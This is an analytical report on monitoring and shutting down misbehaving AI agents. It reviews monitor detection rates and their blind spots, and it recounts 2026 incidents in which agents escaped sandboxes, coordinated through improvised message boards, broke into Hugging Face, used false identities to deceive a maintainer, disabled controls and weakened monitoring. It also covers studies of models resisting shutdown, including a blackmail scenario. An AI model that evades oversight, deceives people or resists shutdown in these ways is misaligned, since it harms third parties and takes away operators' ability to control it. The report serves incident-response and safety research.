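| Test material | Month | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks in artificial runs (187) | February | 91% |
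| Simple attacks supplied by UK AISI (37) | February | 100% |
| Real runs edited by hand to include an attack (5) | February | 5 of 5 |
| Artificial runs with dangerous or scheming behaviour | April | 100% |
| Real internal runs chosen for recklessness or security risk (7) | April | 5 of 7 |
| Strategies devised by a METR tester with medium effort (10) | April | 7.5 of 10 |
| The METR tester's best strategy | April | About 0% |
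| A hard public benchmark (20) | April | 87% |
| The hardest variant of that benchmark | April | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | April | 1% |

The monitor did best on artificial attacks and worst against a skilled person who spent three weeks looking for its weaknesses. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit the worst of these weaknesses without being told about them. It also thinks the hardest benchmark variant resembles Anthropic's own set-up less than the other variants do. Both points are reasonable, but the first is a judgement about one model and may not hold for a more capable one. The seven real internal runs are probably the most realistic row, but they are far too few to give a reliable rate.

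People also don't see everything the prompt-and-reply monitor flags, because Anthropic's second filter discards 95% of it. When Anthropic slipped five staged attacks into a day's traffic, the filter kept four. But it dropped two real incidents that the monitor had flagged, in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The filter emphasises the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, and these incidents looked like accidents.

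Axios reports a worse result for monitoring from an Anthropic test with 40 specially designed simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. Half the attacks were never caught, and only 8 were caught every time. The other 12 must have been caught between one and nine times each, so the average detection rate in a single trial was between 23% and 47%. Axios says the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour, which fits the share of attacks caught at least once but would overstate the chance of catching an attack in a single trial.

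More worryingly, the monitor missed the same attacks repeatedly. Twenty of the 40 escaped detection in all ten trials, when no more than about three should have if every attack had the same chance of detection in each trial. The monitor apparently tends to miss particular kinds of attack, so running it again on the same material would help much less than using a different monitor or a person.

One of Anthropic's arguments for offline monitoring is that a misaligned model which attacked once would probably attack again, giving its monitors more chances. Anthropic treats each good opportunity to attack as a roughly independent decision. On that assumption, exactly one attack is most likely when the model attacks once on average. Even then, the probabilities are about 37% for no attacks, 37% for one and 26% for two or more, so Anthropic is right that "never or at least twice" is more likely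 than exactly once. But responders who have already seen an attack can rule out "never", and at that rate there is about a 58% chance that it will be the only one. If they wait for a second attack, it may never come, or the monitors may miss it because of the same blind spot.

Newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions. But the chain of thought was the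 best evidence of motive in the July investigation, and responders can expect to learn less from it as models change in this way.

### Monitoring that fails unnoticed

Detection rates hold only if the monitoring is working and someone receives the alert. In July, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running an evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

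Anthropic has had similar failures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that agents in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another case, in which a single setting switched off both a filter for dangerous biological content and the logging of anything the filter would have flagged. Both stayed off for eleven months. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and a later review of them found no evidence of concerning misuse.

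A monitor that has stopped working looks the same from outside as one with nothing to report. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of the company's monitoring during coding tasks, and said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation for this behaviour".

Responders who plan to leave a system running can test for this by sending the monitor a transcript they know is bad and checking that a person gets the alert. They should also deny the agent access to the monitor's settings and to the second set of records that helps expose falsified transcripts.

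### The observer problem

Even when the surveillance equipment works perfectly, a system that suspects someone is watching may behave differently, so good behaviour under surveillance is weak evidence of safety.

A day without misbehaviour is weaker evidence that a system is safe if the system suspects it is being watched, and how much weaker depends on how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. Suppose responders think there is a 20% chance that SalesGenie is dangerous, and that a dangerous agent would misbehave on nine days out of ten. After one day without misbehaviour, they can lower their estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous agent would suspect surveillance and misbehave on only one day in ten, the same day lowers the estimate only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but in a real case responders would also need some idea of what the system knows about its situation to judge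 how far to lower their estimate.

Most of the relevant evidence is about whether models recognise tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025), in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. It measured whether the models committed sabotage, how readily they distinguished the scenarios from real use, and how well they could do so. A model that commits no sabotage may be behaving well because it recognises the test, so the sabotage results have to be interpreted alongside the recognition results.

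By March 2026, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 was over the model's awareness of being tested, which METR thought might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected more. The problem seems to have grown since. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that the true rate of awareness may be higher still because Astra puts less of its reasoning into words. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

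Recognising a test is different from suspecting surveillance during real work, and responders to an actual incident have an advantage over testers because the situation is real. Anthropic relies on this difference by using evidence from real internal use as its main safeguard against being misled by test-aware models. It uses staged audits mostly for extreme situations that ordinary work doesn't produce. But responders' own actions may reveal that they are watching. If SalesGenie loses access to Drive an hour after the odd query and is then moved to an unfamiliar machine, it has some evidence that somebody noticed the query.

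A system that suspects it is being watched doesn't always behave well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they expected the scorer to read their transcripts. Misbehaviour under observation is therefore much easier to interpret than good behaviour. If SalesGenie tries to get the strategy document again while it has reason to think someone is watching, its owners have little reason to expect it to behave better unobserved.

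## What happened when operators stopped agents, and when they let them run?

In four incidents in 2026, people found AI agents doing things nobody had asked for and had to decide whether to stop them. The agents had often been running for days before anyone responsible noticed, and much of the activity was already over by then. Only one incident clearly includes a decision to let the agents keep running in order to learn from them.

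### OpenAI's June alert

The first signs came in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On May 8, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory, the internal package store, and failed. On May 12, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload a file it couldn't get. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly using information from the notes.

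Around the same time, about six weeks before the attack, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and agents getting internet access that the company did not allow. OpenAI doesn't explain in its report what the team did about either problem, or whether anyone considered stopping the runs.

The next opportunity to stop the agents came on June 27. The day before, agents in an ExploitGym run had gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts for themselves. A security tool then alerted OpenAI that something was scanning machines on its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required", and it continued.

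OpenAI doesn't say whether the staff did this to learn more about the agents or because they thought the activity was harmless, but the evidence in its report suggests fairly strongly that they weren't trying to learn. "Not required" sounds like a judgement that there was no need to act. If the staff had decided to observe the agents, one would expect extra logging, a time limit and someone assigned to follow them, but OpenAI mentions none of these. A check of Artifactory's administrators would presumably have exposed the new accounts, but responders reported finding an unauthorised account only on July 5. On July 5 and 6, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board, although responders had identified it more than a week earlier. Staff who kept the agents running to learn from them would normally have passed on their most surprising finding.

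The activity may have looked harmless because ExploitGym asks agents to break into software. Responders who traced a network scan to ExploitGym may have thought the agents were simply doing the test. This is a guess about the staff's reasoning, which outsiders have not examined closely. The review by Wijk and colleagues covered June 26 to July 13, but Redwood Research notes that it focused mostly on the period from July 7, and METR (2026) lists OpenAI's own investigation process as out of scope.

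The extra week caused harm inside OpenAI. The first confirmed case of agents running their own programs within Artifactory came on June 29, two days after the alert. The agents kept using the server so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. OpenAI then took it offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, and told the software's developer about the flaw that the agents had exploited. Learning about the flaw was useful, but responders could have found the evidence on the day of the alert, because the agents had exploited the flaw on June 26.

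### The restart in July

Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a similar step a week later, when it replaced the server and blocked the routes it knew the agents had used. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and by 00:06 UTC on July 8 agents had reached the public internet again, this time through a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the developer knew about.

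Responders had treated the problem as a weakness in one server. They hadn't dealt with the agents' tendency to look for such weaknesses and tell one another about them, and the people in charge didn't know how far that had gone. If OpenAI had ended the run in June, made the same repairs and restarted on the same terms, the result could easily have been the same. The restart therefore looks like at least as serious a mistake as the decision on June 27.

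Letting the earlier activity continue had another drawback, because some of the agents were still in training. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were available. Agents had learned to use improvised channels in training, and OpenAI thinks this probably made it more obvious to them in July that they could use Artifactory as a message board. A model in training can learn from misbehaviour that goes unstopped, and ending the run later won't erase that learning from its weights.

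Between July 9 and 13, the agents' activity grew into the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production system, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials and some internal data. Nobody in charge of OpenAI's response knew about the break-in, so OpenAI never chose to let it happen. OpenAI acted only after an alert on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. That alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems. By then, agents had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research computing and may have exposed some of its internal services to the internet.

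OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after it investigated that alert, and on July 20 it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It ended all training and use of the research model on July 25. The company accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and it has since tightened its rules for responding to alerts.

### Messages on a German wiki

While the first message board was growing inside Artifactory, other agents were leaving messages in public. They had timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they could read web pages but weren't allowed to write to them. They found a way to post anyway on a German-language wiki with only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The first successful posts appeared on May 24. On June 16 the agents began to coordinate on a large scale, and made about 13,000 edits in a week. Many had received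 the same questions, so an agent could copy an answer another had already worked out. They also shared ways around their restrictions.

A group of AI researchers found the posts in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026). The researchers attribute the agents to OpenAI because of the internet addresses they used and because many had the company's name in their own. Reuters also cited two unnamed sources. When the story broke, OpenAI declined to respond to the findings until it had read the researchers' report.

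One of the wiki's moderators was the first person to face a decision. The moderator could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, or switch anything off, but could delete pages, and did so in alphabetical order. One agent noticed and made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that the page would last longer.

The deletions destroyed a little evidence. The wiki's history keeps any edit of more than 64 characters, and another site that the agents used keeps edits of more than 100, so the researchers could rebuild most of the deleted pages. A few pages can't be recovered, and the lost text is probably mostly short messages. The researchers also never had the agents' chain of thought, which is a much larger gap in the evidence.

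The moderator's interference also let the researchers see an agent work out the order of the deletions and adapt to it. If the pages had stayed up, the archive would have been slightly fuller, but the agents would have had a more reliable place to cheat. Deleting the pages was reasonable, and no records would have been lost if someone had copied them first.

A decision at OpenAI seems to have ended most of the activity. On June 21, people using internet addresses registered to the company's headquarters began to visit the wiki. The agents had edited it on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on June 22 and returned only briefly on July 1 and 2. The researchers infer that OpenAI intervened. The timing fits, though the tasks could also have ended around then. OpenAI later told ITPro that its investigation was ongoing and that the Hugging Face break-in remained the most serious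 incident (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

If OpenAI did step in, it acted quickly once its staff had seen the wiki. But the company seems to have done little else with what its staff found. Five days after the posts stopped, on-call staff, who may never have heard of the wiki, saw other agents using another improvised message board and let them continue. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident doesn't explicitly mention the wiki.

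Outsiders learned about it only on September 4. Willison quotes Reuters as saying that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the consequences of the July break-in. "Weeks" seems too short given the visits in June, unless the staff who looked at the wiki knew about it long before senior officials did. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the researchers' report, told Axios that OpenAI should have disclosed the incident immediately. A disclosure on June 22 would have reached Hugging Face more than two weeks before the attack began. Hugging Face might not have been able to prevent the attack with such a general warning, but it might have guessed sooner what kind of intruder it faced.

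The agents did little harm on the wiki. They cluttered a site that hardly anyone used and made work for its moderator. According to ITPro, they also edited other people's pages, including the personal websites of technology workers in Poland.

### AISI stops everything within an hour

AISI had much stronger evidence than OpenAI's staff had in June, and it acted much faster. It was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks where agents practise attacks) in 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents could therefore reach the outside world without escaping from anything.

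On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

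AISI doesn't describe any debate about whether to keep watching, but the case for stopping was strong. An agent was trying to deceive members of the public who had not agreed to take part, and AISI had transcripts it could use to study the agents afterward.

AISI took an hour to respond to the alert, and most of the misbehaviour had happened by then. It had begun three days earlier, on July 25. Nobody at AISI saw it because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. In those three days, one agent created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people, left hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems might follow them, and offered to collaborate with other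 agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

AISI learned most of this after the shutdown. Over the following hours and days, it reviewed all 122 runs, using software to scan the transcripts and experts to read them, and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Seventeen of the actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs (21%) with Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, and the other two occurred in 1 of the 35 runs (3%) with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found none in the 44 runs with the other five models.

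These figures weaken the worry that the behaviour would be hard to reproduce after a shutdown. In ten independent reruns, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 57% for all the models together and about 90% for Mythos 5 alone. The true chance could be lower, because some of the agents were using what earlier agents had left behind.

The review also found mistakes in the test. In some runs, AISI's instructions had wrongly led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended limits. These mistakes can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

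AISI still can't tell when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. Running the agent for another day would probably have produced more transcripts with the same ambiguity. It might also have shown whether the agent would return under yet another identity, an option it had considered, and whether that would have fooled the maintainer. But finding out would have meant experimenting on the maintainer, a volunteer, without consent.

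AISI has found no real-world harm, though it says several cases came close. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it was dangerous opened it in a sealed environment. Shutting down the agents did not remove the material they had already put online, so AISI had to work with GitHub to take it down and notify the people the agents had contacted.

### Epoch AI opens a message line

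Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, is the clearest example of someone deciding to watch agents. The agents came from an experiment by Trajectory Labs, a research company testing whether AI models would break rules when given an impossible task. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish news article, Trajectory Labs told the agents to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, FrontierMath, and repeatedly told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

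On October 20, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrator passwords and private test logs. When Epoch noticed the traffic, it directed requests to a decoy and opened a message line for the agents to write to its staff. Over three hours, the decoy received 36,411 requests, more than three a second, and the line received 487 messages. Epoch also found more than 200 attempts to access FrontierMath evaluation logs.

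From the messages, Epoch could see more clearly than from ordinary traffic records that some agents were posing as real Epoch employees, and others as engineers or auditors who needed the test data. Because the agents were lying about who they were, the messages were better evidence of their methods than of their purpose, and Epoch needed the operator to learn the purpose. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the operator, Trajectory Labs, found the activity in its transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. So Epoch was deliberately observing the agents during the same three hours in which the company running them hadn't noticed what they were doing.

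The two organisations then agreed to continue the tests on a local copy of the website. On October 23, some agents realised they were using a copy, got past a redirect meant to keep them away from the real site, and connected to it. Trajectory Labs blocked the address they had used, and one agent found another. The company then blocked all direct connections to Epoch, but an agent retrieved the site's public pages through an outside service. Trajectory Labs learned by accident that its attempt to isolate the agents from the site hadn't worked.

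From October 26, Epoch agreed to further tests knowing that the agents had internet access. The agents reached its live systems again, sent more than 65,000 requests to the decoy, and repeated their attacks on the site's database and their attempts to impersonate staff. Going by these accounts, this phase mostly confirmed what Epoch already knew. It may also have produced results that the press didn't report, such as better estimates of how often the agents misbehaved.

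The researchers seem to have learned more from other parts of the work, which didn't require access to Epoch's live site. A separate technical analysis found that the agents had built a message board in a shared store of software packages, much as OpenAI's agents had done. One agent used the board to share a way to break into a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, and another used that method to obtain credentials. In the final phase, Trajectory Labs put agents in sealed environments with no network and gave them a fake control that supposedly blocked their connection. TecnoAndroid reports that the agents disabled it in all three complete runs.

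Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on November 2 until it had carried out a risk assessment and added new protections. It admitted it had started the tests without Epoch's consent and had relied on the model's built-in safeguards without further oversight. The company apparently stopped because it decided it had not been running the tests safely. These accounts contain no report of a particular attack that forced the suspension, or of a judgement that the researchers had learned enough.

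The press accounts differ on some points, including the number of agents. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports 80, while the other two report about 40 for the first day. The larger figure may cover more of the experiment. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October and states that the agents accessed no private data.

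### Watching on purpose and failing to notice

The table lists OpenAI's June and July decisions separately because the company had different evidence each time. The operator is whoever was running the agents.

| Incident | Time before the operator noticed | Time from noticing to stopping | Did anyone let the agents run in order to learn? | Main source of information | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
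| OpenAI, June | About a day after agents gained administrator rights | 8 days, ending in an outage | No sign of it | Evidence found after the outage | Agents controlled an internal server |
| OpenAI, July | 11 days after agents reached the internet | About a day | No | Stored transcripts and messages | Break-in at Hugging Face, and rebuilding at both companies |
| German wiki | About 4 weeks | About a day, if OpenAI intervened | No sign of it | The wiki's edit history | Clutter and a few lost pages |
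| AISI | 3 days | Less than an hour | No | Stored transcripts | None found, but agents targeted real people |
| Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs | Until the next morning | 12 days, with several changes to the tests | Yes | Live messages, transcripts and later tests | Repeated probing, but no private data accessed |

In the July, wiki and AISI incidents, the agents ran unnoticed for 11 days, about four weeks, and three days, respectively. After noticing, the operators took a combined two days or so to stop all three. Earlier detection would have reduced the time the agents spent misbehaving far more than an instant shutdown after each alert, which would have removed only a small part of it.

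The investigators' discoveries about the Hugging Face attack are weak evidence for surveillance as a policy, because an operator who hasn't noticed a problem takes on all the danger of keeping the system running and can't step in. The industry learned a lot from the transcripts about how agents can coordinate, and nobody would have them if OpenAI had stopped its agents for good in June. But Hugging Face suffered much of the harm that produced this knowledge without ever agreeing to it, whereas Epoch at least consented to the tests from October 26.

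The June alert falls between deliberate observation and a failure to notice, since OpenAI's staff saw the activity and left it alone. It is useful to classify such decisions by what the operator did differently afterward. Epoch set up a decoy and a message line, which limited what the agents could reach and recorded what they did. OpenAI reports no such measures in June, so its decision is better described as an underestimate of the problem.

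### The limits of four cases

AISI stopped its agents quickly and found no harm, while OpenAI let its agents run and they went on to attack Hugging Face. These outcomes don't establish that stopping quickly is safer, because operators choose partly on the basis of how serious the activity looks. AISI had seen an attack on a real project, whereas OpenAI's responders in June had seen strange behaviour on an internal network. The outcomes also depended on luck and on other people. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code on July 26, the harm could have been much greater even with the same response from AISI on July 28.

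Nobody can rerun these incidents with the opposite decision. OpenAI's failed restart is a reason to doubt that a shutdown on June 27 would have prevented the attack, but it isn't proof. Epoch lost no private data while it watched the agents, but it had noticed them on the first day and could put a decoy in front of them. Another website might not be able to do the same safely.

The four incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because the public hears mainly about agents that left visible traces or whose operators chose to publish. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found that agents had been using a web security service to get around their restrictions since at least March 6, at least two months before the earliest activity in the incidents already known. They link some of this activity to groups of agents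 that others had attributed to OpenAI. More incidents may well remain undiscovered. Operators have little reason to write a public report when they stop an agent at the first odd query, or when they watch it for an hour, learn something useful and then switch it off. So we can't tell from the published cases how often either choice goes well.

Two of the four cases involve OpenAI agents within the same few weeks, and these agents may have had similar training, so the cases aren't independent. The agents in all four cases were working on tests or training tasks, many of them impossible or close to it. An agent doing ordinary work for a customer may behave differently. Much of the evidence about the decisions comes from the organisations that made them. For example, OpenAI is the only source for what its responders knew on June 27.

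Nobody has reported that an agent in any of the four incidents copied its weights to another machine or resisted being switched off. The operators had to deal with leftover accounts, files and credentials, but as far as anyone knows they didn't have to find hidden copies. So these incidents provide no direct evidence about the situation where the case for keeping a system running is strongest.

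## When does switching off fail or make matters worse?

In the 2026 incidents, operators could end their agents' processes because they controlled the machines the agents ran on. Shutdown may be harder in other cases. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on civilisational risk, the argument that people can simply switch AI off assumes that they can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A shutdown can miss copies, the system can resist it, and people may put it off because they need the service. Always shutting down misbehaving systems might also give them a reason to hide.

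### Copies that nobody has found

A responder who ends every process they know about may still leave copies on other machines, jobs scheduled to start later, and the same model working for other customers. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people stop dangerous machines, Perez (2026) points out that many parties share control over an AI agent, so stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

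He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked the technical means to stop agents and physical systems, and the legal authority to stop harms such as deepfakes and fraud. The 80% may overstate how often people fail to stop a system, because an agent that somebody stops early may never cause an incident worth reporting.

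Suppose SalesGenie has copied itself onto ten machines and its owners have found seven of the copies. They can stop the seven now, or watch them until they lead to the other three and then stop all ten together. The table compares the two plans with invented numbers. It assumes the copies don't spread and each hidden copy has a 50% chance each day of contacting a watched copy. A copy-day is one copy running for one day.

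| Time | Chance that watchers have found all three | Copy-days if the owners stop seven at once | Copy-days if all ten keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13% | 3 | 10 |
| 2 days | 42% | 6 | 20 |
| 3 days | 67% | 9 | 30 |
| 5 days | 91% | 15 | 50 |
| 7 days | 98% | 21 | 70 |

Five days of watching would give the owners about a 91% chance of finding every copy, but all ten copies would keep running, for a total of 50 copy-days. If the owners stopped the seven immediately, the three hidden copies would take nearly 17 days to reach the same total. So if every copy-day is equally harmful, five days of watching is worthwhile only if the hidden copies would otherwise run for longer than that. The owners might find the three sooner in some other way, for example from saved logs, which would favour stopping the seven at once.

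Waiting looks much worse if the copies spread. If every copy makes one more each day, the three survivors grow back to ten in about 42 hours and reach 96 after five days, while ten copies left alone reach 320. Stopping the seven doesn't solve the problem, but it keeps the number of copies to less than a third of what it would otherwise be. Watchers could solve the problem only by finding hidden copies faster than those copies multiply.

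Watching first also requires the owners to know that there are ten copies. In practice they would know about seven and have to guess whether the total was eight or eighty. The hidden copies have to stay in contact with the watched ones, and the watchers have to notice the contact, which monitors often miss. The owners also need to be able to act on all ten machines at almost the same time, even if other companies own some of them.

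Stopping the seven copies is risky too, because any copies still running may react, as an agent on the German wiki did to the moderator's deletions. A copy that notices seven others have gone silent might move or stop making contact.

Hidden copies are a good reason to keep the system running under surveillance if they spread slowly, do little damage and communicate with copies that people can watch. If they spread quickly or do serious damage, responders should stop the copies they have found and look for the rest by other means.

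### Systems that resist

An agent can't finish its task once somebody switches it off or, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". So an agent that always picks the action that best serves its goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has turned this idea into a theorem. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. On his assumptions, if the agent prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from being shut down, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

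Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this assumption often fails once a person has asked the agent to stop. The agent may have several goals, including respecting people's wishes, and the request is also evidence that carrying on could do harm. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. His argument gives some reason to expect well-trained agents to comply. It is less reassuring about an agent that is already misbehaving, because its respect for people's wishes is in doubt.

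Palisade Research tested whether models resist shutdown in practice, in a paper published in September 2025 and revised in January 2026. According to Thorstad, Palisade gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned each model partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut the model down. It counted a model as resisting if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

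Resistance fell when Palisade told the models to comply with shutdown. GPT-5 then resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When Palisade told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, the rate was 67%. It dropped to 2% only when Palisade said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

One objection is that the models were confused about what people wanted, since they had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown mattered more. Researchers at Google DeepMind reran the test on three leading models and told them how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers said they were shutting the models down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that.

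Palisade's defenders can reply that its instructions to Grok 4 were already fairly clear when the model resisted shutdown two times out of three. Palisade concludes that resistance may be hard to eliminate in some leading systems and some situations. In an emergency, responders may also give unclear instructions or have no time to explain them to an agent in the middle of a long task.

The results are better evidence that models sometimes put their task ahead of an interruption than that they want to survive. This distinction matters for prevention, because developers can easily give clearer instructions, but it matters less to a responder whose shutdown has just failed. Even a 2% rate of resistance could cause trouble in a large group, such as the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, where it would mean about 14 resisting.

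The resistance rates Palisade measured can't be applied directly to a real incident. Thorstad notes that they come from one task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of widespread resistance. The three that resisted most date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently. He also describes an experiment with more at stake, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

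In Palisade's test, the model could interfere with the shutdown. An operator who stops a process from outside doesn't need the agent's cooperation, as long as the agent can't reach the controls. But it might reach them. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of part of the company's research computing. Perez argues that nobody can guarantee a stop that depends on the agent itself, so regulation should rely on limited permissions and on outside controls that work without the agent's cooperation.

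The risk that a system will resist is mostly a reason to shut it down sooner, because surveillance gives it more time to find the controls, collect passwords or copy itself. The main exception is when responders doubt that their first attempt would work. A failed attempt may warn the system, so it could be worth taking an hour to check which controls it can reach before trying.

### Services that people need

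A shutdown also stops whatever useful work the system was doing. If SalesGenie handles customers' orders as well as reports, shutting it down partway through an order could leave customers charged for goods that nobody ships. Perez compares this with chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the chemical release it is meant to prevent, so trained operators shut equipment down in a set sequence. He also compares it with railways, where halting one train affects the rest of the network.

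In June 2026 a government order led to a much broader shutdown than it required. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government was concerned about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass.

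Anthropic disputed the order, saying that the bypass was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm. The case suggests that operators may hesitate if their only control cuts off every customer, and they will probably want stronger evidence before using it than if they could stop a single agent. However, the models hadn't escaped or attacked anyone, so the case didn't test how to handle a misbehaving agent.

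*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) warns that people may also be tempted to keep enjoying a system's benefits when they ought to shut it down. The paper describes a case in which a powerful system works well for so long that people come to depend on it completely, and then it shuts itself down.

Dependence is therefore a reason to shut a system down early, before many people rely on it. Once they do, keeping it running under surveillance may be less harmful while the operator arranges a replacement or moves essential work elsewhere. The delay protects the people who use the service, even if the operator learns nothing from it.

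### RAND's last resorts

If copies of an AI have spread worldwide and nobody can find them, a government might consider shutting down the infrastructure they run on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. It assumes that the AI is, or soon will be, spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

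The US government could try to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI can't spread further or coordinate. It could try to disrupt the system that tells networks how to reach one another, but it would need control of nearly all the largest backbone companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. It could instead target the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

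Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but some routes would survive. Any of these methods would also disrupt banking, emergency services and industrial controls. They would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it, and organise that work without the internet.

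An electromagnetic pulse might destroy the hardware. The United States would explode nuclear warheads in space, causing voltage surges in electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

Nobody knows how much equipment an electromagnetic pulse attack would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly protected. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack could do more damage to people's ability to respond than to the AI. Other countries might also mistake it for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

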